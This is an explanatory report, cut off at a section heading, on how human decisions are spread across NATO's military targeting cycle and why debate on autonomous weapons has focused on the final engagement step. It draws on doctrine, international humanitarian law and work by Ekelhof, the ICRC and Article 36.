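# Human control in the military targeting cycle and the focus on the final engagement step

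## What targeting, attack and human control mean

Targeting is the process in which armed forces decide what to attack, check that the law allows it, match a weapon to the target, strike, and assess the result. In a NATO operation, the alliance's political council decides which kinds of target the military may consider. Intelligence analysts then find and describe candidates, reviewers check each one against the law of war and the rules of engagement, planners work out which weapon would suit it, and commanders approve a ranked list. Near the end of this process, the crew that receives a target from the list must still confirm that they have the right person or object before they strike.

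Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues from NATO's published doctrine that targets are selected by gradual narrowing, not by a single act of choice. Staff narrow a large pool of candidates by applying political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria, some of them several times. Planned strikes pass through six phases, and urgent ones through a compressed sequence. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe interdependent decisions, with phases that overlap and return to earlier ones. The engineers who design a weapon or targeting software may also fix the types of target it can recognise long before anyone deploys it.

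"Attack" has a narrower meaning in law. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on how parties may fight, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Under this definition, a ship that fires at an incoming aircraft is carrying out an attack, but an analyst who adds a building to a target list is not, even though that entry may determine what a later attack hits.

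### Autonomous weapon systems

The debate about human control has centred on autonomous weapon systems (AWS). The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an AWS as a weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 edition had "human operator", but deleting "human" changes little because the new directive defines an operator as a person.

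The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, uses a very similar definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user knows what sort of object will trigger the weapon but does not choose the particular object, and probably will not know which one it will strike, or exactly when and where.

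Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated AWS because a mine also fires in response to whatever triggers its sensor. The US directive excludes mines from its scope, so the two definitions apply to different sets of weapons even though they are nearly identical. The ICRC does not count autonomy in other tasks, so a drone that navigates by itself but waits for a person to pick the target is not an AWS.

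Selecting and engaging a target are known as the critical functions. Few people dispute that engaging means applying force. Selecting is harder to define, and diplomats have spent years trying to agree on its meaning. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in force since 1983, is a treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the main international forum on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) and works by consensus.

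The GGE chair's draft of June 2026 lists three functions, "identify, select, and engage". Sari doubts that the extra verb helps. Typically an operator tells the weapon to look for vehicles of a certain description, and the weapon finds one. If "selecting" covers both choosing the category and finding an instance of it, no weapon selects alone. If it covers only finding the instance, the weapon does select alone, but the definition leaves out the operator's contribution. Sari would rather ask how the operator and the system divide the work. The US directive takes the narrower reading, in which selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a target, because a model is a class.

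### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but leaves the use of force to people. It may describe a situation, predict what an enemy unit will do, or propose a course of action. The US military's Project Maven, for example, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora system reportedly compares phone, imagery and location data before flagging a possible target to an analyst.

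Blanchard and Bruun place AWS in the execution phase of targeting, whereas decision-support systems can be used in almost any phase. They also write that an AWS that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will strike unless something prevents it, while the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

The boundary is less firm in practice, because the same equipment can fall on either side of it depending on a setting. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policymakers look at how a force configures and commands a system as well as at what the manufacturer built.

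### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms classifies weapons by a person's position relative to "the loop", the repeated sequence of detecting, deciding and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until that person acts. With a person on the loop, it can fire by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With people out of the loop, the weapon needs no supervisor once it is active, and it often operates where supervision would be impractical.

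The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is blurred. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, treats the difference as one of degree. It classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area as out of the loop because the gun selects and engages targets by itself, even though the commander who switched it on can also switch it off. The entry puts Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, in the same class because a person's ability to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's. The ICRC describes close-in defence guns as human-supervised, which would put a person on the loop. Its description is based on the existence of a stop control, whereas *Warfare* bases its classification on how likely anyone is to use that control in time.

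The term "semi-autonomous" causes similar confusion. *Warfare* uses it as another name for on-the-loop systems. The US directive instead classifies a weapon that fires by itself under supervision as an "operator-supervised" AWS, and reserves "semi-autonomous" for weapons meant to engage targets that an operator has already selected.

The loop in these phrases also covers only a small part of the targeting cycle. A pilot who presses the weapon release is in the loop even if software proposed the target and nobody spent more than a minute checking it.

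### The final engagement step and the last human decision

The final engagement step is when a person or machine confirms a specific person or object as the target and releases force against it. The last human decision is the last time a person makes a choice that affects the strike. The two happen at the same moment with a rifle, but newer weapons can separate them by seconds or much longer.

With a remotely piloted drone, the last human decision and the release of force happen at almost the same time. The crew watches the target on a screen at a distant control station, confirms it and fires. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) wrote in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that the drones of that time had relatively little automation and that a person controlled any use of weapons throughout. If the crew guides the missile by laser, it may be able to steer the missile away after launch,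 so the last human decision comes slightly after the release of force.

When a missile locks on to its target after launch, the last human decision is the launch, and a machine completes the final engagement step. The operator picks a target, say a particular warship, and fires towards it. The missile's seeker switches on later, searches the area in front of it and locks on. The US directive still classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on. If a ferry has sailed into the search area in the meantime, the missile may lock on to the ferry. The operator's choice of target therefore guarantees a correct strike only if the scene stays roughly as it was when the operator made that choice.

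Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies use against incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it. Once the crew activates it, it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input. The person who activates the gun doesn't choose a specific target, because the missile it will shoot down may not have been launched yet. A supervisor who sees the engagement coming and has time to think about it makes the last human decision by letting the gun fire. If the missile arrives too fast for that, the last human decision was to activate the gun, perhaps hours before. The directive requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a weaker requirement than being able to prevent the first shot.

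The gap is widest with a loitering munition that seeks its own target. This expendable aircraft carries a warhead and circles over an area until something matches its target profile, then dives on it. Sari lists two Israeli models, Harpy and Harop, among the systems comparable to Phalanx. If the target is an air-defence radar, the operator chooses the signal profile, the area and the time of launch. The munition finds a radar later, out of the operator's sight and possibly out of contact, since such weapons are built partly to reach places where communications fail. Without a working link, the launch is the last human decision, and nobody can call off the strike if the situation on the ground changes, for example if a family shelters beside the radar.

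Phalanx and the munition both meet the definition of an AWS, but the delay matters far more for the munition. An incoming missile remains a lawful target however long the gun has been on, and there are usually few civilians nearby at sea. Over land, it is not safe to assume that a target will remain lawful or that few civilians will be nearby.

### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, places three main duties on anyone who attacks. These duties apply to every weapon, including AWS, which the law does not mention by name.

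The principle of distinction, in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank is military by nature, but a school becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use, and may stop being one the next day.

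Proportionality, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law contains no formula for weighing the two. Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

Article 57 sets out the precautions that put these limits into practice. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and, where circumstances permit, give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist as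 customary law, as the ICRC notes, and custom binds even states that never ratified the Protocol, including the United States.

Article 57 assigns the duties of verification, choice of weapon and proportionality to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This includes staff and commanders who may be far from the weapon and may finish their work well before it fires. The article does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, and that duty lasts until the strike. The Protocol spreads legal responsibility across the targeting process, which works well enough when a person is present whenever a duty applies. With an AWS, no one has to be present at the end, and lawyers disagree over whether users can complete verification before they activate the weapon.

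### Human control

Human control has no agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre trace the most common phrase, "meaningful human control", to a 2013 report by the non-governmental organisation Article 36. They studied weapons then in use and proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure of acting lawfully, and that proper design, testing and training should make the weapon controllable. The US directive instead calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

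Neither formula ties control to the moment of firing. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to shoot at an enemy beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile, yet in their view the pilot has meaningful control. If they are right, that control comes partly from the people who tested the sensors, trained the pilot and wrote the rules for when to fire. Others would insist that a person must still choose each target, whoever controls those earlier steps.

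## What people decide at each stage of the targeting cycle

### Decisions before any operation

People make some of the decisions that shape a strike years before the operation begins. Engineers determine what a weapon's sensors can detect, how far it can travel and whether anyone can call it back after launch. Test crews measure how well it performs. For a bomb, one standard measure is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle within which half of the bombs should land. Planners later need such figures to judge how close to a house they can drop a bomb. Instructors teach crews how to use the weapon and where it tends to fail.

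Lawyers also review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can reject a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or ask for changes to a seeker that confuses buses with missile launchers. They cannot know where a commander will use the weapon or who will be nearby.

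With an AWS, settings chosen in advance replace some of what a person would otherwise do during the attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts the available controls into three kinds. Users can restrict the weapon by limiting what types of target it may attack, where it operates and how long it stays active, and by making sure that someone can switch it off. They can control the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians away with barriers and warnings. They can also supervise the weapon while it runs and intervene if something goes wrong.

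If mission planners give a radar-hunting loitering munition a smaller search area, there are fewer objects it could mistake for a radar. A shorter flight leaves less time for the situation on the ground to change.

### How NATO divides the work

On paper, decisions follow a set order once an operation is expected. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the work into six phases: objectives and guidance, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. This edition was still current in mid-2026, although its parent document, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), is newer. Across the six phases, staff consider non-lethal measures, such as cyber operations and information campaigns, as well as bombing.

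The US armed forces follow almost the same sequence under their own doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). In their targeting school's student guide, the Joint Chiefs call the first phase "end state and commander's objectives" and add prioritisation to the title of target development. The more important differences are in the US reservations to the NATO text, some of which affect what counts as a lawful target.

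Doctrine describes how targeting should be done, and *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes how practitioners do it. Ekelhof attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than fifty specialists, including intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers. She argues that the debate on autonomous weapons should cover more than the weapon itself. She worked from the 2016 edition of the NATO doctrine, so a few of her terms and lists differ from the current ones.

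Ekelhof also followed a single mission in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that gives her own views, not the organisation's. A pilot flies an F-16 to bomb a military compound at night in thick cloud and heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use GPS to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. The post begins with the pilot's briefing, and the NATO doctrine shows what other people would already have had to decide about the compound.

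### Objectives and guidance

The North Atlantic Council, in which every NATO member has a representative, first decides that military intervention is necessary. It sets the political aims and any constraints, and authorises a level of collateral damage. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's top operational commander, proposes "target sets", broad categories such as air defences or military storage sites. The Council must approve these before anyone can act on them. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation, then translates these decisions into military objectives and tasks.

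The main document from this phase is the targeting annex to the operation plan. It records the approved target sets, who may authorise which strikes, what counts as positive identification of a target and how staff must estimate collateral damage.

Wrongly included categories of target are easiest to remove at this stage. A government's objection to including the electricity grid could spare every power station in the country. But nobody can yet spot a mistake about a particular building, because nobody has proposed individual targets. In the F-16 mission, the Council would have approved a target set that includes military facilities, and would normally never have heard of the compound.

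Ekelhof writes that the Council's guidance is often very broad and vague, which makes it hard for staff further down to tell whether a given target serves the purpose of the campaign. She quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people absorbed in the daily routine can lose sight of the objectives and slide into "blind target servicing".

### Target development

In target development, staff move from categories of targets to specific people, places and objects. Ekelhof divides this stage into analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation, though she notes that these steps are hard to separate in practice.

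Analysis starts with the enemy's systems. For an air-defence network, analysts work out how the radars, command posts, missile batteries and power supplies depend on one another, and which losses would weaken the network most. They then open a folder on each candidate target and record what it is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. At a more advanced level, they also consider how the enemy might make up for its loss.

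The work can take months and often requires outside expertise. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery. A bomb in the wrong place could start a large fire, endanger nearby residents and wreck a plant that the attacker may later have to pay to rebuild. The staff would need someone who knows refineries, and perhaps a specialist in ways of stopping production without explosives.

Vetting checks the intelligence in the folder. If the folder describes a building as a barracks, the person vetting it asks whether the evidence supports that and is still up to date. NATO removed the term from its doctrine in 2021, saying that vetting is a national responsibility, but kept a similar step called quality control. Intelligence staff coordinate this step at least one level of command above the task force, so people who did not build the folder examine it.

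At the validation stage, a board considers whether the force should and may act against the target at all. The task force commander, or someone the commander has appointed, chairs the board, which reviews the folder with operations, intelligence and legal staff. According to Ekelhof, the board asks whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if the force left it alone.

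Two boards could answer the legal question differently on the same evidence. When it is unclear whether a normally civilian object, such as a school, is contributing to military action, NATO presumes that it is not. The United States entered a reservation on this point, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that adopting one might require more certainty than combat allows.

The board's decision determines which list the target goes on:

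- The joint target list holds validated targets. A place on it does not authorise a strike.
- The restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions attached. The commander may, for example, forbid an attack in daylight or rule out a certain weapon, and the entry must state how long the restriction lasts and who can lift it.
- The no-strike list holds places that the law or NATO policy protects, such as hospitals and churches.

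NATO and the United States also disagree about when a place on the no-strike list loses its protection. Under the NATO text, forces may attack a hospital that the enemy uses as a command post only if it has stopped working as a hospital. The United States objects that an enemy could then shield a command post by putting it in a hospital that still treats patients. It considers the military use enough to end the protected status, though forces would still have a separate duty to weigh harm to civilians.

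The land, air, maritime and special operations commands nominate the validated targets they want the force to act on. Staff then rank the nominations against the commander's objectives to produce the joint prioritised target list. Ekelhof, following the older edition, treats this list as the product of target development, but under the current doctrine, staff draft it during capabilities analysis and the commander approves it afterwards.

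Target development gives people their best opportunity to discover that a supposed barracks is a disused factory. But the information in the target folder goes out of date. Ekelhof describes how insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre and then leave, with local people moving back in a week later. Unless someone updates the folder, it will still list the hospital as a command centre.

Speed and volume add to the difficulty. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. She reports that NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. The Royal United Services Institute's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) reports that several countries, including the United Kingdom, have made targeting central to their modernisation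 plans, and that one European general wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each, one day's targets would take 500 hours to review. Any force that aims for such numbers will rely heavily on software, and the institute recommends clear frameworks for meaningful human control and accountability wherever automation is used.

By the end of this phase in the F-16 example, intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander would all have agreed that the compound is a military objective and recorded its exact position.

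### Capabilities analysis

Staff next work out how to deal with each target. Choosing the weapon is called weaponeering. The weaponeer recommends the type, number and mix of weapons that should produce the desired effect, and may suggest a non-lethal alternative. For a fixed compound under thick cloud, a GPS-guided bomb such as a JDAM makes sense because it needs only coordinates, whereas a laser-guided bomb needs someone to keep a beam on the target. With the GPS-guided bomb, the strike can also go ahead without anyone in the aircraft seeing the compound.

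Ekelhof notes that people often confuse weaponeering with the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the attack's harm to civilians and civilian objects. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. A certified analyst looks at the target's location and how close it is to anything civilian, then models the attack with different weapons, methods and times of day to see which would reduce the risk. For the compound, the analyst concluded that the risk was low provided the pilot's side took certain precautions.

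The commander uses the estimate to make the legal judgment on proportionality. Some states set a limit on expected civilian deaths, known as a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, above which the decision moves to a higher authority. A strike below the limit can still be unlawful. For example, a commander may have the authority to approve an attack on a single supply truck but be obliged to refuse if it would probably kill several civilians, because the harm would be excessive for so small a military gain.

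Analysts can see at this stage that a bomb is too powerful for a street, or that a clinic stands within range of the fragments. Their information about the people nearby is less reliable. Casualty estimates rely on population density tables, and NATO tells planners to specify which tables they use. A table gives a typical figure for a kind of place, so the estimate will not include three families who moved into a guardhouse yesterday unless someone has seen them arrive.

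The staff may also lack data they need, because usually only the states that own a weapon have the technical details of its effects. NATO relies on its members for weaponeering, collateral damage estimates and the precise measurement of coordinates. The phase ends with a list of nominated targets and a draft of the joint prioritised target list.

### The commander's decision

The draft goes to a coordination board, which the task force commander normally chairs. Ekelhof describes a meeting at which the chief targeting officer, the legal adviser and the head of operations brief the commander on each target. The commander can approve the target, reject it or suspend it, for instance because the intelligence is insufficient. Once approved, the joint prioritised target list is a formal order to the land, air and other component commands, each of which receives its share of the targets.

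If a target is especially sensitive, or the expected collateral damage exceeds what the task force commander may accept, the decision goes up to the Supreme Allied Commander and possibly to the Council. A representative of the state that supplies the aircraft can also refuse to let them take part in a particular strike, even if NATO has approved it. The Royal United Services Institute recommends that allies align their targeting policies, procedures and systems, partly to prevent redundant strikes.

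The commander, unlike an analyst working on one folder, sees the whole campaign and may know that friendly troops will need a certain bridge next week, or that a strike would upset negotiations. But the board depends mostly on the folder for facts about the target. If analysts have misidentified the compound, everyone at the meeting sees the same wrong description, and only a person with separate information is likely to notice. NATO calls for formal records of the decisions and the advice given, especially during target development and at this stage, so that investigators can later establish who knew what.

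### Mission planning and execution

Planners in the component command now repeat much of the earlier work in finer detail for a specific mission. In an air operation, they produce an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to targets. Their superiors' approval does not relieve them of responsibility. NATO expects those who carry out an attack to apply the law to the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also applies to them.

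According to the ICRC post, the F-16 pilot receives a target package before take-off that contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the collateral damage estimate, the recommended weapons, the exact aim points and the weather forecast. The pilot then flies the mission in six steps that air forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO now adds "exploit" before "assess", a step in which the force takes advantage of any opportunity the strike creates.

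Finding a target normally means detecting it. The compound's position is already known, so the pilot only has to fly to the area from which the bomb can reach it. Fixing a target means focusing sensors on it and confirming what and where it is. In cloud and rain, the pilot will typically not confirm the compound by sight, and instead relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the people who validated the target.

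Tracking means keeping the identification current and, where possible, following the movements of civilians in the area. A building does not move, so this pilot mostly continues to navigate. In the target step, someone checks the remaining restrictions and gives final approval. The pilot loads the coordinates, along with the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should arrive, unless the crew did so before take-off. Because the expected collateral damage is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without calling headquarters again.

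To engage, the pilot waits until the aircraft is within range, then presses a switch when the computer indicates the best moment for release. Pilots call this "pickling", and it is the last human decision in the attack. The bomb then follows satellite signals to the coordinates.

The pilot can judge whether the aircraft is where it should be, whether the coordinates in the computer match those in the package, and whether the equipment seems to be working. Someone in the cockpit can therefore still catch a wrong digit. But the pilot cannot tell whether soldiers still use the compound or whether civilians have taken shelter there. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis in any of the six steps.

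Much of this is due to the weather and the weapon. On a clear night, a pilot with a good camera might see a bus at the gate and hold fire. Even in cloud, headquarters staff may be able to intervene, since they monitor the mission and can direct changes. If they learn that the compound has changed hands, they can call the pilot off until the bomb leaves the aircraft.

### Assessment

After the strike, staff establish whether it achieved what the commander wanted. They estimate the damage to the target, check whether the weapon performed as expected and document the harm to civilians. They then recommend either attacking again or removing the target from the list, and their findings inform the guidance for the next cycle. NATO also calls for a system to track civilian casualties.

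Although assessment can't help anyone hurt in the strike under review, it can prevent a repetition if staff discover, for example, that their source was wrong about several buildings or that a type of bomb often lands beyond its target. But Ekelhof points out that collateral damage is not always visible from the air and that someone may have to visit the site. She adds that the wider effects are even harder to measure. A crater on a runway shows up in a photograph, but a raid meant to weaken public trust in a government may have no visible result for months.

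The F-16 pilot has little to report because cloud hides the compound. Until other sources can provide more information, the assessment may confirm only that the bombs hit.

### What dynamic targeting leaves out

The compound was a deliberate target, meaning staff knew about it early enough to take it through the full cycle. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for this or that the force did not expect, usually within the current 24 hours. Some are already on a list, but nobody had found or scheduled them. Others are new, and staff must develop, validate and prioritise them while the opportunity lasts. "On-call" targets fall between deliberate and dynamic targeting, because planners prepare the attack in advance but leave the time open.

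Suppose a drone crew spots a mobile missile launcher among trees beside a farm. The launcher may drive off within minutes, so there is no time for an analyst to study the farm for several weeks, for a higher headquarters to check the intelligence at length or for a full board to meet. A handful of people still have to identify the launcher, estimate the harm to the people on the farm and approve the strike, but they do this quickly and with fewer chances to correct one another. The aircrew may also know less. According to the ICRC post, pilots on such missions receive only the information they need to hit the target effectively, and in some cases do not know what type of target it is.

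Commanders try to make up for the lost time by deciding more beforehand. For the most urgent cases, known as time-sensitive targets, NATO uses a matrix that sets out which targets qualify, who may approve an attack and how much collateral damage is acceptable. The duty officer then has to decide whether the launcher fits an entry. Even so, NATO accepts that attacks on such targets may involve higher risk.

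The shorter process has the advantage of fresh information. The drone crew is looking at the launcher now, while the folder on the compound may be weeks old. An experienced targeting specialist told Ekelhof that more time has not always brought greater success, though nearly every planner would welcome it.

Self-defence bypasses most of the targeting process. NATO's targeting procedures do not apply to close combat, and they do not limit a soldier's right to respond to an actual or imminent attack. NATO also recognises "combat engagement", an attack outside self-defence that is too immediate for even dynamic targeting. Ekelhof left defensive weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot out of her analysis because self-defence mostly falls outside the process. When a crew sets one of these weapons to fire by itself at incoming missiles, people have already made most of the choices by designing and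 testing it, training the crew, setting the rules of engagement and deciding to switch it on. The law still applies in these situations. Belgium stated this in a reservation to the NATO doctrine because it thought a diagram in the text suggested otherwise.

### The control points

The table follows a deliberate strike from the design of the weapon to the assessment of the damage.

| Stage | Who decides | What results | Errors that people can catch | Errors that they cannot yet see |
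|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, testing, legal review and training | Engineers, test crews, lawyers, instructors | Test results, legal review, operating limits, trained crews | A weapon that is inaccurate or unlawful by nature | Misuse in a particular place |
| Objectives and guidance | North Atlantic Council, Supreme Allied Commander, task force commander | Targeting annex to the operation plan | A category of target that does not serve the aim or should be off limits | Any mistake about a specific building or person |
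| Target development | Intelligence analysts, legal advisers, validation board | Target folders; joint, restricted and no-strike lists | Wrong identification, weak sources, a protected site | Changes after the last update |
| Capabilities analysis | Weaponeers and collateral damage analysts | Weapon recommendation, damage estimate, draft prioritised list | A weapon too powerful for the surroundings | Civilians who arrive later or whom nobody has observed |
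| Commander's decision | Task force commander, or higher authority for sensitive targets; national representatives can refuse to take part | Approved prioritised list, which serves as an order | A conflict with the wider plan, excessive expected harm | A false description that everyone at the table shares |
| Mission planning | Component commanders and their planners | Air tasking order and target package | Outdated intelligence, an unsuitable time or route | Events between the briefing and the strike |
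| Execution | Pilot or crew, with headquarters monitoring | Release of the weapon or a decision to abort | Wrong coordinates, faulty equipment, and visible changes at the target if sensors allow | Anything hidden by weather or walls; changes after release |
| Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Damage assessment, advice to attack again or stop | Wrong aim points, faulty weapons, estimates that were too low | Casualties that nobody reports or investigates |

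## The case for regulating the final engagement step

People can prevent a wrongful strike at many stages, but most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons concentrate on the moment of engagement. This is partly because several historical circumstances would have drawn attention there whether or not it was the best place for a rule. Defenders of this focus also have reasons for it, and the history doesn't affect how strong those reasons are.

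### How attention settled on the last step

Sari notes that most definitions of AWS are based on selecting and engaging targets, so regulation that uses such a definition has to begin at the point of engagement. A guided bomb that hits a school because analysts misread a photograph is not an AWS, so a treaty on AWS would not apply to it.

The choice of forum narrowed the subject further. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, published a report on these weapons. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalls urging governments to move the discussion from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where she felt it belonged. Sixteen countries there supported taking it to the CCW. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members agreed the same year to discuss "emerging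 technologies" in this area. They can negotiate a protocol on a particular type of weapon, such as a mine or laser, but the CCW would be an odd place to set rules for how intelligence staff compile target lists.

The word "emerging" also encouraged people to think about future machines. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes a debate in which people have often treated autonomy in lethal systems as still to come. Yet Phalanx, Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system and loitering munitions like Harpy have had autonomous functions for decades.

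Most of the public equates targeting with a strike. In IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*, a report on the launch of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, Thomas Nash of Article 36 warned against giving a machine the power "to decide who lives or dies". Earlier steps, such as a validation board meeting, are less newsworthy. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) compares the targeting process to an iceberg, in which the weapon becomes visible only after people have made many critical decisions.

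Governments also keep much of the earlier work secret. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) gives a British example. Ministers told Parliament that by October 2012 the country's Reaper drones had used 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs. But the government did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons and kept its rules of engagement confidential.

Diplomats paid some attention to the stages before the strike. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a diagram that the GGE's chair released in April 2018, showing where human control might matter. The diagram followed the life of a weapon from research and development through testing and deployment to use and abort, but it had no separate phase for building a target list.

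### From "individual attacks" to the "final interaction"

The demand for meaningful human control over individual attacks began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013, a minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that going from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be lawful if the system could assess the legal principles properly, though it expected that to be very difficult. Article 36 replied that someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a general promise of control rules out very little. It asked Britain to promise human control over each attack.

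Article 36 listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reasons for treating a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) explained why it had chosen the attack as the unit of control. The law already requires people to make judgments about each attack, including whether the target is a military objective. An attack may involve several explosions and several targets, so the organisation was not asking for a new decision before every shot. It worried that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack". If a commander could treat a month of strikes across a province as one attack, a single judgment at the start might cover many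 strikes that would be unlawful on their own. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic also asks for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", and concludes that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee it.

By April 2015, the ICRC was using the term "critical functions" at CCW meetings, which shifted the emphasis from the attack to the tasks of selecting and engaging a target. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, applauded this approach in a statement to the GGE and preferred it to broad terms such as "in the loop" and "appropriate human judgment" (ICRAC, 2018). The new wording made it easier to say which weapons were at issue, but it left out the planners whom Article 36 had included. Similar wording later entered national policy.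 According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, Britain now considers it unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, lists the GGE's documents for August 2018, including a joint working paper by Estonia and Finland on categorising these weapons. The two delegations' best-known phrase is "final interaction between a human [and] a weapon system before that system delivers force". Amoroso and Tamburrini quote it in their 2019 report for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, to identify the issue they consider most crucial, namely which decisions a weapon must leave to its human operator.

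The three phrases can refer to different times. Suppose an operator launches a radar-hunting munition at noon and it dives on a radar at two o'clock. The final interaction happens at noon, the munition performs the critical functions at two, and the attack covers the whole period. Whether anyone controlled the attack depends on what the operator knew at noon and could still do afterwards. A rule about the final interaction would therefore not bring a person back to the moment of the strike unless it also specified what that person must know and how soon the strike must follow.

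Estonia (2019) told the GGE that the necessary control comes from a combination of human interventions rather than any single one. In its view, human control is a practical way to comply with international law, and no separate legal rule requires it.

### The last chance to stop

Before a strike, a commander can withdraw approval for the wrong building and an analyst can correct a target folder, but nobody can undo the strike itself. Every earlier mistake also has to pass through the final engagement step before it hurts anyone, so a person at that step may catch errors of any origin, including those nobody foresaw when setting up the earlier checks.

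Amoroso and Tamburrini describe this as a fail-safe role and consider it especially important for weapons that rely on machine learning. Researchers who probe such systems have found strange and potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily notice and avoid.

A person can act as a fail-safe only if they can see what is wrong and have time to act. The F-16 pilot above the clouds could notice a wrong digit in the coordinates but could not see a family sheltering in the compound. The ICRC (2019) said that a supervisor needs enough time and a means to intervene, such as a communication link or physical controls. It warned that even then, supervision is "not a panacea", because operators may trust the machine too readily, lose track of the situation or feel detached from the consequences.

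Waiting can also have irreversible results, since an incoming missile may kill a ship's crew if they hesitate. The argument for a human check is therefore strong when a delay would do little harm, as with a truck parked in a village, and much weaker when the crew has only seconds to save the ship.

### Facts that change and targets that appear late

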